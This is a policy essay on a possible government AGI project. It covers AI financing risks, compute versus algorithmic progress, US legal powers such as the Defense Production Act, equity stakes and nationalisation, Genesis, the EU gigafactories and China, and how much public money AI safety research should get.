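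The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. According to the Bank's figures, reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year, and their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank says these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

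A government could then offer loans or guarantees, which may be the best case for public capital, though this would maintain the present pace rather than raise it. The support might also come when government borrowing is expensive. The Bank reports that several rich countries already pay close to the highest interest on their debt in two decades, and that AI investment may be pushing rates up. For now, the companies can still borrow. In August, an Epoch study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute, but that was before share prices fell this autumn.

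### Algorithms and the value of spending

Compute may be a less reliable proxy for progress than has been assumed so far. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He credits fast algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve more with the same number of operations.

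On Berg and Ho's assumptions, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 14,500 H100s for 100 days. At their 2025 prices, the hardware would cost about $660 million, a little more than Amazon's planned capital spending for one day. The run they imagine for a national project would be 2,000 times as large.

"Most" allows for exceptions, and these may include the most important models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, forum user backslashN (2026) notes that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replies that the figure is still compatible with a higher number for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and guesses that the next, larger model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. Even if this outsider's guess is right, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ would be more than a hundred times larger than what a leading developer is planning.

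Kaplan's data also include a model that scored lower than another despite better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, while o3 scored 149. The article attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. The numbers are rough because the companies measure pretraining on different data and the test conditions varied, but a 12-point gap is hard to explain by those differences alone.

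Better methods can make up for a lack of chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the four- to fivefold gain from consolidation is equivalent to about ten months of algorithmic progress. A rival with a quarter of the compute could close the gap by copying ten months' worth of methods, and a developer's methods are harder to guard than its weights. Spending would therefore produce a shorter lead than the increase in compute alone would imply. According to Epoch, the Chinese company Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. That would be a severe disadvantage in a contest over the largest possible training run, but a much smaller one if 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a frontier model.

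The same facts make a project harder to police. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said that a rule covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable ones, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, the company has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

None of this makes compute unimportant, and Kaplan himself still counts it among the most important resources for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

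(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If a merger gave one group of researchers 4.5 times as much compute for experiments, their progress would speed up by a factor of 4.5^0.45, or about two. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and models algorithmic progress as a spillover from investment in compute. In this model, AI cannot keep improving itself through software alone, so a country that slowed its spending on chips would eventually slow its algorithmic progress too.

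I would not put much weight on the exact exponents, which nobody has measured well.

If the formula is even roughly right, a national project would do better to spread its chips over thousands of experiments than to put them all into one giant run. The headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which describes a single run, would then be the wrong measure of the project's computing power.

### Would the chips arrive in time?

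Berg and Ho, writing in July 2025, assumed that a project would have three annual budgets by the end of 2027. No such project has begun. If one started buying hardware in 2027, the same formula, with two more years of falling prices, would give about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2029. The fourfold trend would lead to a training run of about that size at around the same time without any project.

Some forecasters expect the decisive developments well before then. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published new estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They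 also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a higher bar than most definitions of AGI.

Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Their various extrapolations from this figure give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that a naive extrapolation from the same METR report leads to superintelligence within a year.

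There are good reasons to be cautious about the forecast, which relies heavily on one report about one company. Tadepalli argues that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once one allows for the company's growing stock of research chips. The group's dates also change a lot. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group has also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their earlier scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75 per cent.

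If the November forecast is right, a data centre that a government orders in early 2027 will probably open after the forecast event, and a large power station certainly will. The government could then affect the outcome only through existing chips, by pooling them, guarding them or limiting their use. Lifland and colleagues want limits on their use because they think companies are not on track to align such a system. If the forecast is several years too early, there is time to build, and public help with power and permits could substantially increase the country's compute.

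## What powers do governments have, and what have they begun?

A government needs legal authority more than money to pool or limit chips that already exist. The US government can, in rising order of force, buy from companies, lend to them, take shares in them, order them to put government work first, or take them over. In 2026 it has used all of these powers except the last, though mostly on industries other than AI.

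### Buying and lending

When a government buys AI, both it and the seller can set conditions. The US Defense Department's contract with Anthropic originally ruled out using the company's models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic resisted. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, according to a New York Times report quoted by Currier (2026). As a customer, the government could only stop buying. Losing the government's business doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much, since investors valued the company at more than $900 billion by June, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington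 Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026).

Governments can use loans and loan guarantees to get things built that private lenders consider too risky. Title III of the US Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, allows both, along with direct purchases and promises to buy. *Unleashing the Defense Production Act to Boost Domestic Energy*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, describes how the White House invoked it five times on 20 April 2026 for different parts of the energy industry. Each time, the White House declared an energy system essential to national defence and allowed the Department of Energy to finance it. A president could probably use Title III to help power AGI data centres without a new law, as long as Congress had provided the money.

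One danger of the Defense Production Act is political favouritism. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the latest funds went to a pipeline that will carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to subsidise favoured industries under the Act. AGI is easier to connect with defence than a gas pipeline is, so the Act's national defence requirement would do little to stop a president from favouring one developer.

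### The equity debate of 2026

Under Trump, the US government has taken stakes in at least ten companies, including the chipmaker Intel. In May 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to give about $2 billion in grants to IBM, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computing, in exchange for shares. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, puts the government's stake in GlobalFoundries at a reported 1 per cent.

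The idea of doing the same with AI developers came partly from OpenAI, which in April proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and could pay its returns to American households. By June, White House officials had been discussing a stake with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year, according to a CNBC report that Deutscher summarises.

On 1 June, Senator Bernie Sanders announced the most radical proposal, a bill that would force leading AI companies to transfer half their shares to the government. He wanted to spend the proceeds on health care, education and housing. On 5 June, Trump confirmed that he was considering public stakes as well. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). He added that he and Sanders were not far apart on some of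 the economics. But according to the news site NOTUS, the White House plan relied on companies giving up shares voluntarily, and the money might go straight to households.

The legal basis was unclear. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, wrote that no legal mechanism for such a plan existed. The Defense Department has also had trouble legally justifying stakes it already holds. Lawfare reports that at a Senate hearing Jack Reed, a Democrat, pointed out that the Defense Production Act does not mention equity. A Pentagon official promised to send Congress the department's legal reasoning but would not say when. Donated shares may raise fewer legal problems than shares a company has to trade for a grant, but someone would still need authority to hold them.

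Trump kept promoting the idea. On 22 June, *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported that he wanted the stakes to make the American people rich. At the start of July, the Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of OpenAI. According to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), Altman had in mind a wider scheme in which every leading AI company would hand over the same share. He had also talked to Sanders.

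PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reports that, according to a source who spoke to Reuters, Anthropic and the White House had never discussed a stake. NOTUS had written a month earlier that the administration was talking to several leading developers besides OpenAI, so either Anthropic was not among them or one of the sources was wrong.

No deal seems to have followed. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want the government as a shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. This would explain why a company might offer a stake worth tens of billions of dollars for nothing.

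### What a 5 per cent stake would decide

At OpenAI's June valuation of $850 billion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or a little over $300 for each American household if the government sold it and shared out the money. The stake would bring in no regular income until the company paid dividends. PYMNTS also notes that nobody had settled whether earnings would go to the Treasury, where Congress decides how to spend them, or to a separate fund whose control the parties would fight over.

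A 5 per cent stake in ordinary shares would give the government one vote in twenty at shareholder meetings. The stake would not let it choose a training run, delay a release or see the results of safety tests. Nor could the government elect a director, because OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board. Even Sanders's 50 per cent stake might not give the government control if the shares carried no votes or another body kept the right to choose directors.

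The terms of a government's stake in a company matter more than its size. When the US government took about 10 per cent of Intel in 2025, it agreed to have no seat on the board and to vote with the board on most matters. That same year it received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a single share with a veto over certain decisions, such as moving the company's headquarters. A golden share in an AI developer could carry a veto over large training runs, and the company would give up almost no equity. The reported terms of the OpenAI offer include no such right.

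A stake would also give the government a reason to regulate the company less strictly. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this conflict. If a forced pause cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, the public fund would lose $8.5 billion, and politicians who had promised households a dividend would have to explain the loss.

The government has controlled developers more closely without owning any of them. In June, the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models because of concerns about their safeguards. The controls, since lifted, gave the government more say over who could use those models than owning 5 per cent of the shares would have.

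### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Act's two main powers of compulsion are in Section 101, titled *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code. They belong to the president, who can delegate them to departments.

One is the power of priority, which lets the president require a company to accept an order that he considers necessary for national defence and to fill it before any other. Officials attach a rating to the order, and the supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers. Rated orders are routine; agencies issue millions of them, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *The Defense Production Act*. The DX rating that the USCC wanted for AI in 2024 is one of these ratings.

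The allocation power goes much further, letting the president decide who gets materials, services or the use of facilities, and on what terms, as far as he thinks national defence requires. The government used it in the Korean War to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. It has hardly used the power since, though Rozenshtein notes that the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies under the Act during the coronavirus pandemic.

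Two limits in the Act matter for AI. First, the president can control how a material is generally distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting defence needs without controls would disrupt that market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". Second, contracts of employment are exempt, so a president could order a company to deliver chips or computing time but could not use this section to make its researchers work for the state.

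Section 708 of the Act also allows voluntary agreements between private companies, including competitors, and gives those that take part a defence against antitrust claims. Trump made these agreements available for medical supplies in March 2020. Developers who wanted to share safety research, or to slow down together, could ask for one. This is probably the least coercive way to use the Act to get the coordination that Aschenbrenner wants from a merger.

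### How the Act could cut developers off from chips

A president who wanted one project to have most of the country's compute could proceed like this:

1. The government makes one developer its contractor and places rated orders with Nvidia for the chips that the project needs.
2. Nvidia fills these orders first and passes the rating on to its American suppliers.
3. Other developers share what is left. If Nvidia could deliver ten million chips in a year and the rated orders covered seven million, everyone else would compete for three million.
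4. If the project needed more, the president could use the allocation power to assign it computing capacity that cloud companies had already installed.

The other developers would keep their shareholders, staff and models but lose the means to train new models, which would in effect consolidate AI development without a merger. A small developer that rents all its computing power could also lose the means to run its existing models.

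The fourth step matters most if AGI is only a year or two away, because priority orders affect only chips that have not yet been delivered. It is also the least legally certain. The requirement to find scarcity and hardship applies to any "material" in the civilian market. Rented computing time looks more like a service, so government lawyers could argue that the government needs no such finding, but a court might well disagree.

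Foreign factories also limit the plan. Nvidia has to obey American orders, but most of its chips come from Taiwan, where the Act has no force. A president could decide who receives finished chips but could not make the factories produce more.

*A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued for adapting the Act to AI because the Act can influence the supply and use of hardware and computing capacity. It suggested that the allocation power might be better kept for emergencies. The *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* in the Code of Federal Regulations already has a section on allocation, which covers controlling a material's distribution in the civilian market.

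### Why the Act's reach is contested

The closest thing to a test was the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. On 24 February 2026, three days before Trump's order to stop using the company's technology, Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act unless Anthropic accepted the department's terms. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes two demands the government might have made.

In the milder version, Anthropic would supply the same model without the contractual limits on its use. The government could argue that it wants an existing product on different terms, which the allocation power seems to cover. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the product and that it offers nobody a version without them. Federal rules let companies refuse rated orders for things they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation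 wording favours the government, though neither side is certain to win.

The government could also have demanded that Anthropic retrain the model to remove its built-in restrictions. That looks much more like ordering a new product, and the Act does not clearly authorise it. Under the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, judges are wary when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous wording. Anthropic could also argue that training a model involves editorial choices protected by the First Amendment, a question the courts have not settled.

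A national AGI project would raise the same problem on a larger scale. The Act's text offers good support for orders to sell computing time or give officials access to a finished model, but much less for orders to train a particular new model or join a merged laboratory. The Act therefore gives a president more power over an AGI project's supplies than over its research.

The present administration reads the Act broadly. In March, the Department of Energy used it to order an oil company, Sable Offshore, to resume pumping in California, where state regulators had kept its pipeline shut after a 2015 spill. Days earlier, the Justice Department had issued an opinion that the federal government could override state law, according to *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels* (Dodge and Tucker, 2026). By the same reasoning, a president might order a power station to supply a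 data centre even if the state had shut the station down.

Rozenshtein points out that officials do not always need to win in court, since a credible threat may be enough, especially when refusing an order can be a crime. In Anthropic's case the threat failed, and the government cut its ties with the company instead. In September, Trump said that the Act and other existing laws already allowed him to rein in dangerous AI. Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that experts warn nobody has tested these laws against frontier models.

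The Act is also temporary. Congress extended it twice for short periods, to January and then to September 2026, and when Phillips wrote, it was due to expire in December. If it lapses, the president will lose its general power over chips and computing services, and could no longer use it to decide who gets the chips. A 1975 law preserves his separate power to give energy projects priority, so he could still speed up power stations for AI.

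### Nationalisation

An American president cannot nationalise AI developers by decree. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. NDU Press (2025), the National Defense University's publisher, treats the case as an outer limit on the Defense Production Act. But Truman had relied on his constitutional powers instead of the Act, so the case shows more broadly that a president needs authorisation from Congress to seize an industry.

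Congress could pass a law nationalising AI companies, but the Constitution would require it to pay the owners fairly. At their June valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost about $1.75 trillion, more than twice Berg and Ho's total cost for a three-year project on the scale of Apollo. The government would get the weights, computers and contracts, but the staff could resign immediately.

One bill before Congress mentions nationalisation by name. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy whose tasks would include developing options for "regulatory or governmental oversight, including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage the development of superintelligence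 if it seems likely to arise.

The bill calls for options and would not authorise a takeover, but its immediate powers are considerable. Anyone developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, on request, give the department the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill would also require, within 360 days of becoming law, a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight.

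The demand for weights could matter more than the word "nationalization". Once officials hold a copy, the state has the model without owning the company, although the bill provides for testing the model, not using it. The department would also hold every leading American model, so a spy could steal them all from one place. The bill does not specify how securely the department should keep them.

The bill's threshold could also miss capable models. It would cover only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and most of the 2026 Claude models took less, according to Kaplan's disclosure for Anthropic in December of that year. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a separate resolution.

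In its commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, found small faults in the bill but called it an exciting step. In February 2026, the AGORA database still listed the bill as proposed. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is stricter and would forbid anyone, including the government, from developing superintelligence. This seems at odds with Sanders's plan for the public to own half of the companies trying to build it.

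### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the American programme that most resembles a national project. The order calls for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but it is about using AI for science and does not mention AGI. The department is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, train models on that data, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and run experiments. It hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

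The order provided no money. In December 2025, the department announced investments of more than $320 million, about half the hardware cost of one 10²⁶ FLOP training run at Berg and Ho's prices. It also signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the mission depends on the frontier developers rather than competing with them. The order gave the department until August 2026 to demonstrate the system on at least one scientific problem.

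Genesis has rules for vetting outside users and protecting data, a modest form of state security. It gives officials no authority over what companies train elsewhere. A government that later wanted an AGI project could build on the laboratories' secure sites and links with developers, but it would need far more chips and a different legal mandate.

### Europe's gigafactories

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). These are very large computing centres that public bodies and companies would finance together. Their stated purpose is technological sovereignty, meaning that European companies and researchers should be able to train advanced models without renting American machines.

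When the Commission presented the idea in 2025, it envisaged about 100,000 advanced chips at each site. Seven such sites would have 700,000 chips, equivalent to 2.1 million H100s if each chip did the work of three. That is about 5 per cent of the nearly 40 million H100 equivalents that the world may have early in 2027. Together, the seven sites could train a frontier model by today's standards, but they would belong to different consortia with many users to serve, so no official could commit them all to one training run.

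### Does China have an AGI project?

American advocates of a national project often assume that China already has one. China does have large state programmes, including a 344 billion yuan fund (about $47 billion) for semiconductors, set up in 2024, and a 60 billion yuan fund (about $8 billion) for AI companies, set up in early 2025. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI throughout the economy. Its targets are more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

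There is some evidence that the Chinese government is interested in AGI itself. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to developing it, and a state-backed laboratory is called the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. But the main Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are separate companies that compete with one another and publish the weights of many of their models. The government would be unlikely to let them publish the weights if it had gathered its best researchers into a secret race for AGI.

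The closest Chinese parallel to the Manhattan Project seems to be in chipmaking. Reuters reported in December 2025 (*How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West in AI chips*) that a secret state-coordinated effort had built a prototype of the machine needed to print the most advanced chips. So the state is willing to run such a project, and it chose the part of the industry that foreign export controls constrain most. China may also be hiding an AGI project, but it has so few chips to spare that a project with enough of them to compete would be hard to conceal.

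Measured against the four things a government can mobilise, the programmes compare as follows.

| Programme | Public money | Infrastructure | State security | State command | Share for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Small: over $320 million announced in late 2025 | Strong: national laboratories' supercomputers and data | Partial: vetting and data protection on its own system | Over its own system only | No set share |
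| EU gigafactories | Moderate: part of about €30 billion | Strong: seven planned computing centres | Slight | Slight | No set share |
| China's programmes | Large: about $55 billion in the two funds alone | Strong: chips, power and data centres | Hard to judge from outside | Strong over companies, with no known AGI project | No set share |

The stated aims of these programmes are scientific output, independence from foreign suppliers and economic growth, and none is mainly a safety programme. Some of the money may still pay for safety work. For example, Genesis or a European gigafactory could give outside researchers computing time to study how models fail, if those who allocate the time choose to.

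## Would more public money make AI safer?

Most public AI programmes pay for chips, power stations and training runs, which make models more capable. Safety funding pays people to work on alignment, study what goes on inside models (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities and monitor them in use. The same organisation often does both kinds of work, so its total budget is a poor measure of its safety effort.

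### Who pays for safety now

Company spending is the hardest to estimate. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed in March that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that means 350 people, and each costs $2 million a year in pay and computing, the total is $700 million a year. The $2 million is my guess, and safety spending is hard to separate from product spending, since a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb is both safety work and part of the product. A big AI budget doesn't guarantee a serious safety effort. SpaceX owns the world's largest AI data centre, yet its subsidiary xAI was one of three companies to get a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), along with DeepSeek and Mistral.

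Philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed $168 million to AI safety research, security and the training of new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Recipients will spend some of these grants over several years.

Governments spend less. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and does its own research, had £66 million for the financial year 2025/26. In October 2025 its parent department planned to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30, which the department described as enough to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025). A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million but didn't specify a period. If spread over the three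 financial years from April 2027, that would bring the budget to £100 million a year. The UK government says its main research funder has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, or £400 million a year.

The institute also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for outside researchers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund at £27 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI. The average grant across the 60 projects was about £450,000.

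All these sums are tiny compared with investment in capability. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 on buildings and equipment for every dollar Coefficient Giving commits this year.

### What Jones's model recommends

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to work out how much safety spending would be worth the cost. He assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and treats existential risk as a chance that everyone dies. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of people.

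His model has three main parts, with these baseline values:

- **Value of life.** US agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. That is about 180 times what a person consumes in a year.
- **Size of the risk.** There is a 1 per cent chance of extinction ten years from now, and spending can remove at most half of it.
- **Effect of spending.** Spending a whole year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. A second year's GDP removes half of what is left, and so on.

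If the country spends *G* years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^*G*.

The baseline calculation then goes as follows:

1. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the risk arrives, so Jones lowers the value of life to $7.5 million. After discounting at 1 per cent a year, this is worth about 120 years of consumption today.
2. Removing the entire 1 per cent risk is worth 1 per cent of that, or 1.2 years' income. Removing the removable half is worth 0.6 years' income.
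3. Jones looks for the level of spending at which a little more would no longer be worth the consumption people give up. He gets 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, or about $4.9 trillion a year at the present size of the US economy.
4. The total is 1.58 years' GDP, and the remaining risk is 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^1.58, or 0.67 per cent.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values, including extinction risks between zero and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the rest. These estimates ignore future generations. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

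### If spending has little effect

Jones recommends spending less if the money is less effective at reducing risk, though the recommendation falls slowly at first. It is 7.2 per cent of GDP if spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk instead of half, and 5.9 per cent if spending can never remove more than a fifth of the total risk. The recommendation also falls if spending is very effective, to 12.5 per cent in one case, because less money is needed.

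If spending has too little benefit, the best amount to spend is zero. Jones's approximate test is to multiply the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove by the number of years and by the value of the removable risk, measured in years of income. If the result is below one, even the first dollar is not worth spending. The baseline result is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, the result would be 0.6, and the country should spend nothing.

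I think the test contains a mistake, and that Jones's percentages are much too high for the risks he assigns them. Ten years of spending removes more risk than one year does, but it also costs ten times as much, so the number of years should cancel out. Without that number, the baseline result is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best spending is zero. The percentages also look too high by Jones's own numbers, since he recommends spending 1.58 years' income to remove a third of a risk but values removing the whole risk at only 1.2 years' income.

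| Case | Jones's result, share of GDP a year | With all ten years' costs counted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0 |
| Baseline, counting one future generation as well | 29.5% | About 5% |

With the correction, it takes a 5 per cent risk to justify spending 8.3 per cent of GDP, and a 10 per cent risk to justify 15.8 per cent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. His conclusion holds for someone who accepts those estimates, but not for someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent and cares only about people now alive. Jones repeated in the published chapter that at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios.

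A much smaller programme is easier to defend. If the United States spent $10 billion a year on safety for ten years, and each of about 340 million lives is valued at $10 million, the $100 billion would pay for itself by lowering the risk from 1 per cent to 0.997 per cent. Jones's baseline implies a little over a third of that improvement, but it also makes the first billion hardly more useful than the hundredth. In practice, funders can start with the best researchers and the most obvious gaps. The programme would be worth it if this made early money three times as effective as he assumes, but nobody has measured whether it would.

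A second economic model, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), gives an even larger figure. Its hypothetical planner, who cares about everyone's welfare, would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to escape existential risk from AI. This holds even if the risk is about 1 per cent, the figure the paper uses to represent the views of Yann LeCun, a leading sceptic. But the planner would be guaranteed great prosperity from AI and no catastrophe, and no research programme can guarantee that.

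### What Hammond would build

Hammond's 2023 plan, an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, is more useful for deciding what to buy. The plan includes joint alignment research by the companies, shared safety rules, a way for academics and other outsiders to study the insides of large models, a cloud service on which the government can train models for its own use, and state-owned data centres for the riskiest models. These data centres would be "air-gapped", meaning not connected to outside networks.

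Officials in the Department of Energy or another civilian agency would oversee the work, but much of the expertise would come from the companies. Independent alignment groups such as Redwood Research would help set research priorities, or might run the project themselves. Hammond expected interpretability to need a great many people. OpenAI had just used GPT-4 to write explanations for every neuron in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 explanations accounted for most of what their neuron did.

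Hammond argued that companies won't do enough of this safety research because it isn't profitable. A company has little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a deliberately inefficient model that is easier to understand. It also takes a large risk by training a model to behave badly so that researchers can study how it does so. Hammond wanted the state to do both. He also proposed that it train models far ahead of the market. He admitted that this might produce a superintelligence by accident, but he preferred to find out under controlled conditions.

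Hammond thought several billion dollars would be enough for the government to get ahead of the market, but Amazon now budgets about that much for capital spending each week. A government that wants early warning would do better to examine companies' unreleased models than to compete with them. Hammond's case for funding unprofitable research has held up better. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes tested each other's models before release, so companies do cooperate a little voluntarily. But it also reports that competition has weakened both companies' safety commitments.

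Lack of money doesn't seem to be holding the leading companies back. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. A safety grant to a company that rich could replace money it would have spent anyway. Public money probably adds more when it pays for work that companies avoid, or for checks that nobody would trust if the companies did them themselves.

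### What limits useful spending

Trained people are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff shortage is the main limit on what it achieves. According to its *Grantmaking* page, the safety organisation FAR.AI has considered only researchers nominated by experts because it lacks the capacity to evaluate more.

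The Alignment Project drew more than 800 applicants from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If the other 41 had all deserved an average grant, funding them would have cost about £18 million more. A government could easily afford that, but it is far less than the $310 billion a year that 1 per cent of US GDP would provide.

Funders can enlarge the field by recruiting from elsewhere. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, start an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. It also approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The people and teams behind such efforts will need time to produce results, so short public grants suit them badly. The Canadian part of the Alignment Project funds its four projects for one year, with a possible second, according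 to CIFAR, the research body that runs it. The main fund has closed to applicants, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

A grant often can't buy **access to frontier models**. The institute offers its grantees credits to use commercial models over the internet, but researchers who can only send questions and read answers can't study the weights. The institute's own staff, more than 100 of them technical, have priority access to top models. A government could extend such access to outside researchers through agreements with developers or by law, which might help them more than larger grants would.

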